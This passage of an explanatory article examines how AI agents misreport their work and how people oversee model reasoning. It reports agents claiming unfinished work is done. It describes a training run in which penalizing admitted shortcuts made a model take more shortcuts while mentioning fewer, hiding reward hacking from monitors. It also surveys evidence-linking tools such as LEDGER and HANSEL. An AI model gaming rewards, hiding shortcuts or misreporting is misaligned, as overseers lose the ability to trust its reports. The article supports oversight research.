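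Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes, but problems in general became less frequent, so misreports may not have become more frequent. For example, if problems fell from 10 to 6 per hundred messages and the share that involved misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per hundred messages. The rise in share was not statistically significant within code-editor sessions or within command-line sessions. Some of it may have come from a shift toward command-line agents, where misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% in code editors.

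Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and messages that make the work sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure. That is plausible, but session logs can't confirm it. The annotators' model couldn't identify the cause of nearly half the misreports.

### How people read a model's reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and users can read this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in this reasoning influence later ones. They took two models' reasoning about simple math problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. They then asked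 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates.

People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than half of the 50 questions right. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). People were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% of the time about Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing.

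The experiment is good evidence that people can't see how one sentence leads a model to write another, but it doesn't show that they would miss a wrong calculation. In one example, a model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the sentence that influenced this step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began its next step by considering what to find first, but it may still have used the same facts and reached the same answer. Removing a fact can also have no effect if the problem repeats it elsewhere.

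People can also miss flaws in the content. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced omissions, contradictions and invented details into models' reasoning about moral scenarios with images, and showed the results to 800 people. Participants often trusted the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed. A confident tone made them scrutinize it less but hardly changed their agreement or stated trust, so asking only about trust would not have revealed this effect.

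In the user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found summaries and after-the-fact explanations of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning easier to understand than the original text. But a summary can drop the sentence that contains the mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even an accurate account of the reasoning can be laid out in a way that makes an error hard to find.

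### When training penalizes what a model admits

Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for earning reward without doing the task as intended was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer of these shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

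Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it would take 126 by the end. It would mention 80 of them in its reasoning, down from 89, and leave out 46, up from 11. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would conclude that the model had improved slightly, when it had become worse.

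In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes the penalty the likely cause, though the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model's training. Users could put similar pressure on self-reports. If they give a thumbs down whenever an agent admits that it skipped the tests, and developers train on those ratings, the agent may learn either to run the tests or to stop admitting when it skips them.

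### Linking claims to the log

One remedy is to attach evidence to each claim. An ordinary log isn't enough because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes, it can show that an agent ran a search without showing which passage supports the agent's later claim.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that supplies these links. The system copies the record of a coding agent's session, including commands, their output and changed files. A second AI agent groups related records and connects them with labels such as "produces," "checked by" and "supports." A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report, follow its links to a test or a table, and open the original record. If the coding agent never ran the tests, the claim that they pass should have no "checked by" link to a test run.

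The copied records are reliable for what they cover, but the links are the second agent's interpretation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and let reviewers inspect how the system built them. The lenient model that had a similar job in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study shows why reviewers need to be able to do this. A wrong link could be worse than none if it persuades the reviewer that someone has already checked the claim.

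Zhang and colleagues tested a related system, HANSEL, with people. It picks out the web pages that an agent relied on for its answer, highlights the relevant parts and keeps the agent's search terms and filters in place. The user can then change a filter to see whether the answer still holds. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence.

Fourteen people each checked eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, and had to accept or correct each one. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary list of source links for the other four, and could open the full log either way.

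| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time when people were correct | 168 s | 130 s |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People were significantly faster and more confident with HANSEL, but not significantly more accurate, with 46 correct answers out of 56 instead of 42. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still failed to give the right answer in 9 of 28 cases. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had done them correctly.

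Links to evidence may be most useful when an answer has none, because their absence gives the reader a clear reason to check it. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, an agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia. It answered from what the model had learned in training, without finding support on any web page, so HANSEL would show no evidence for the answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly propose marking claims such as "all tests pass" when the log contains no action that could have verified them.

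Missing links are also easier for software to detect than bad ones. A claim about tests could link to a real test run that covered the wrong part of the program. Researchers could check whether people notice by giving them reports in which some false claims have no link and others link to a real but irrelevant action. If people rejected the unlinked claims but accepted the linked ones, the links would be helping them catch only the more obvious errors.
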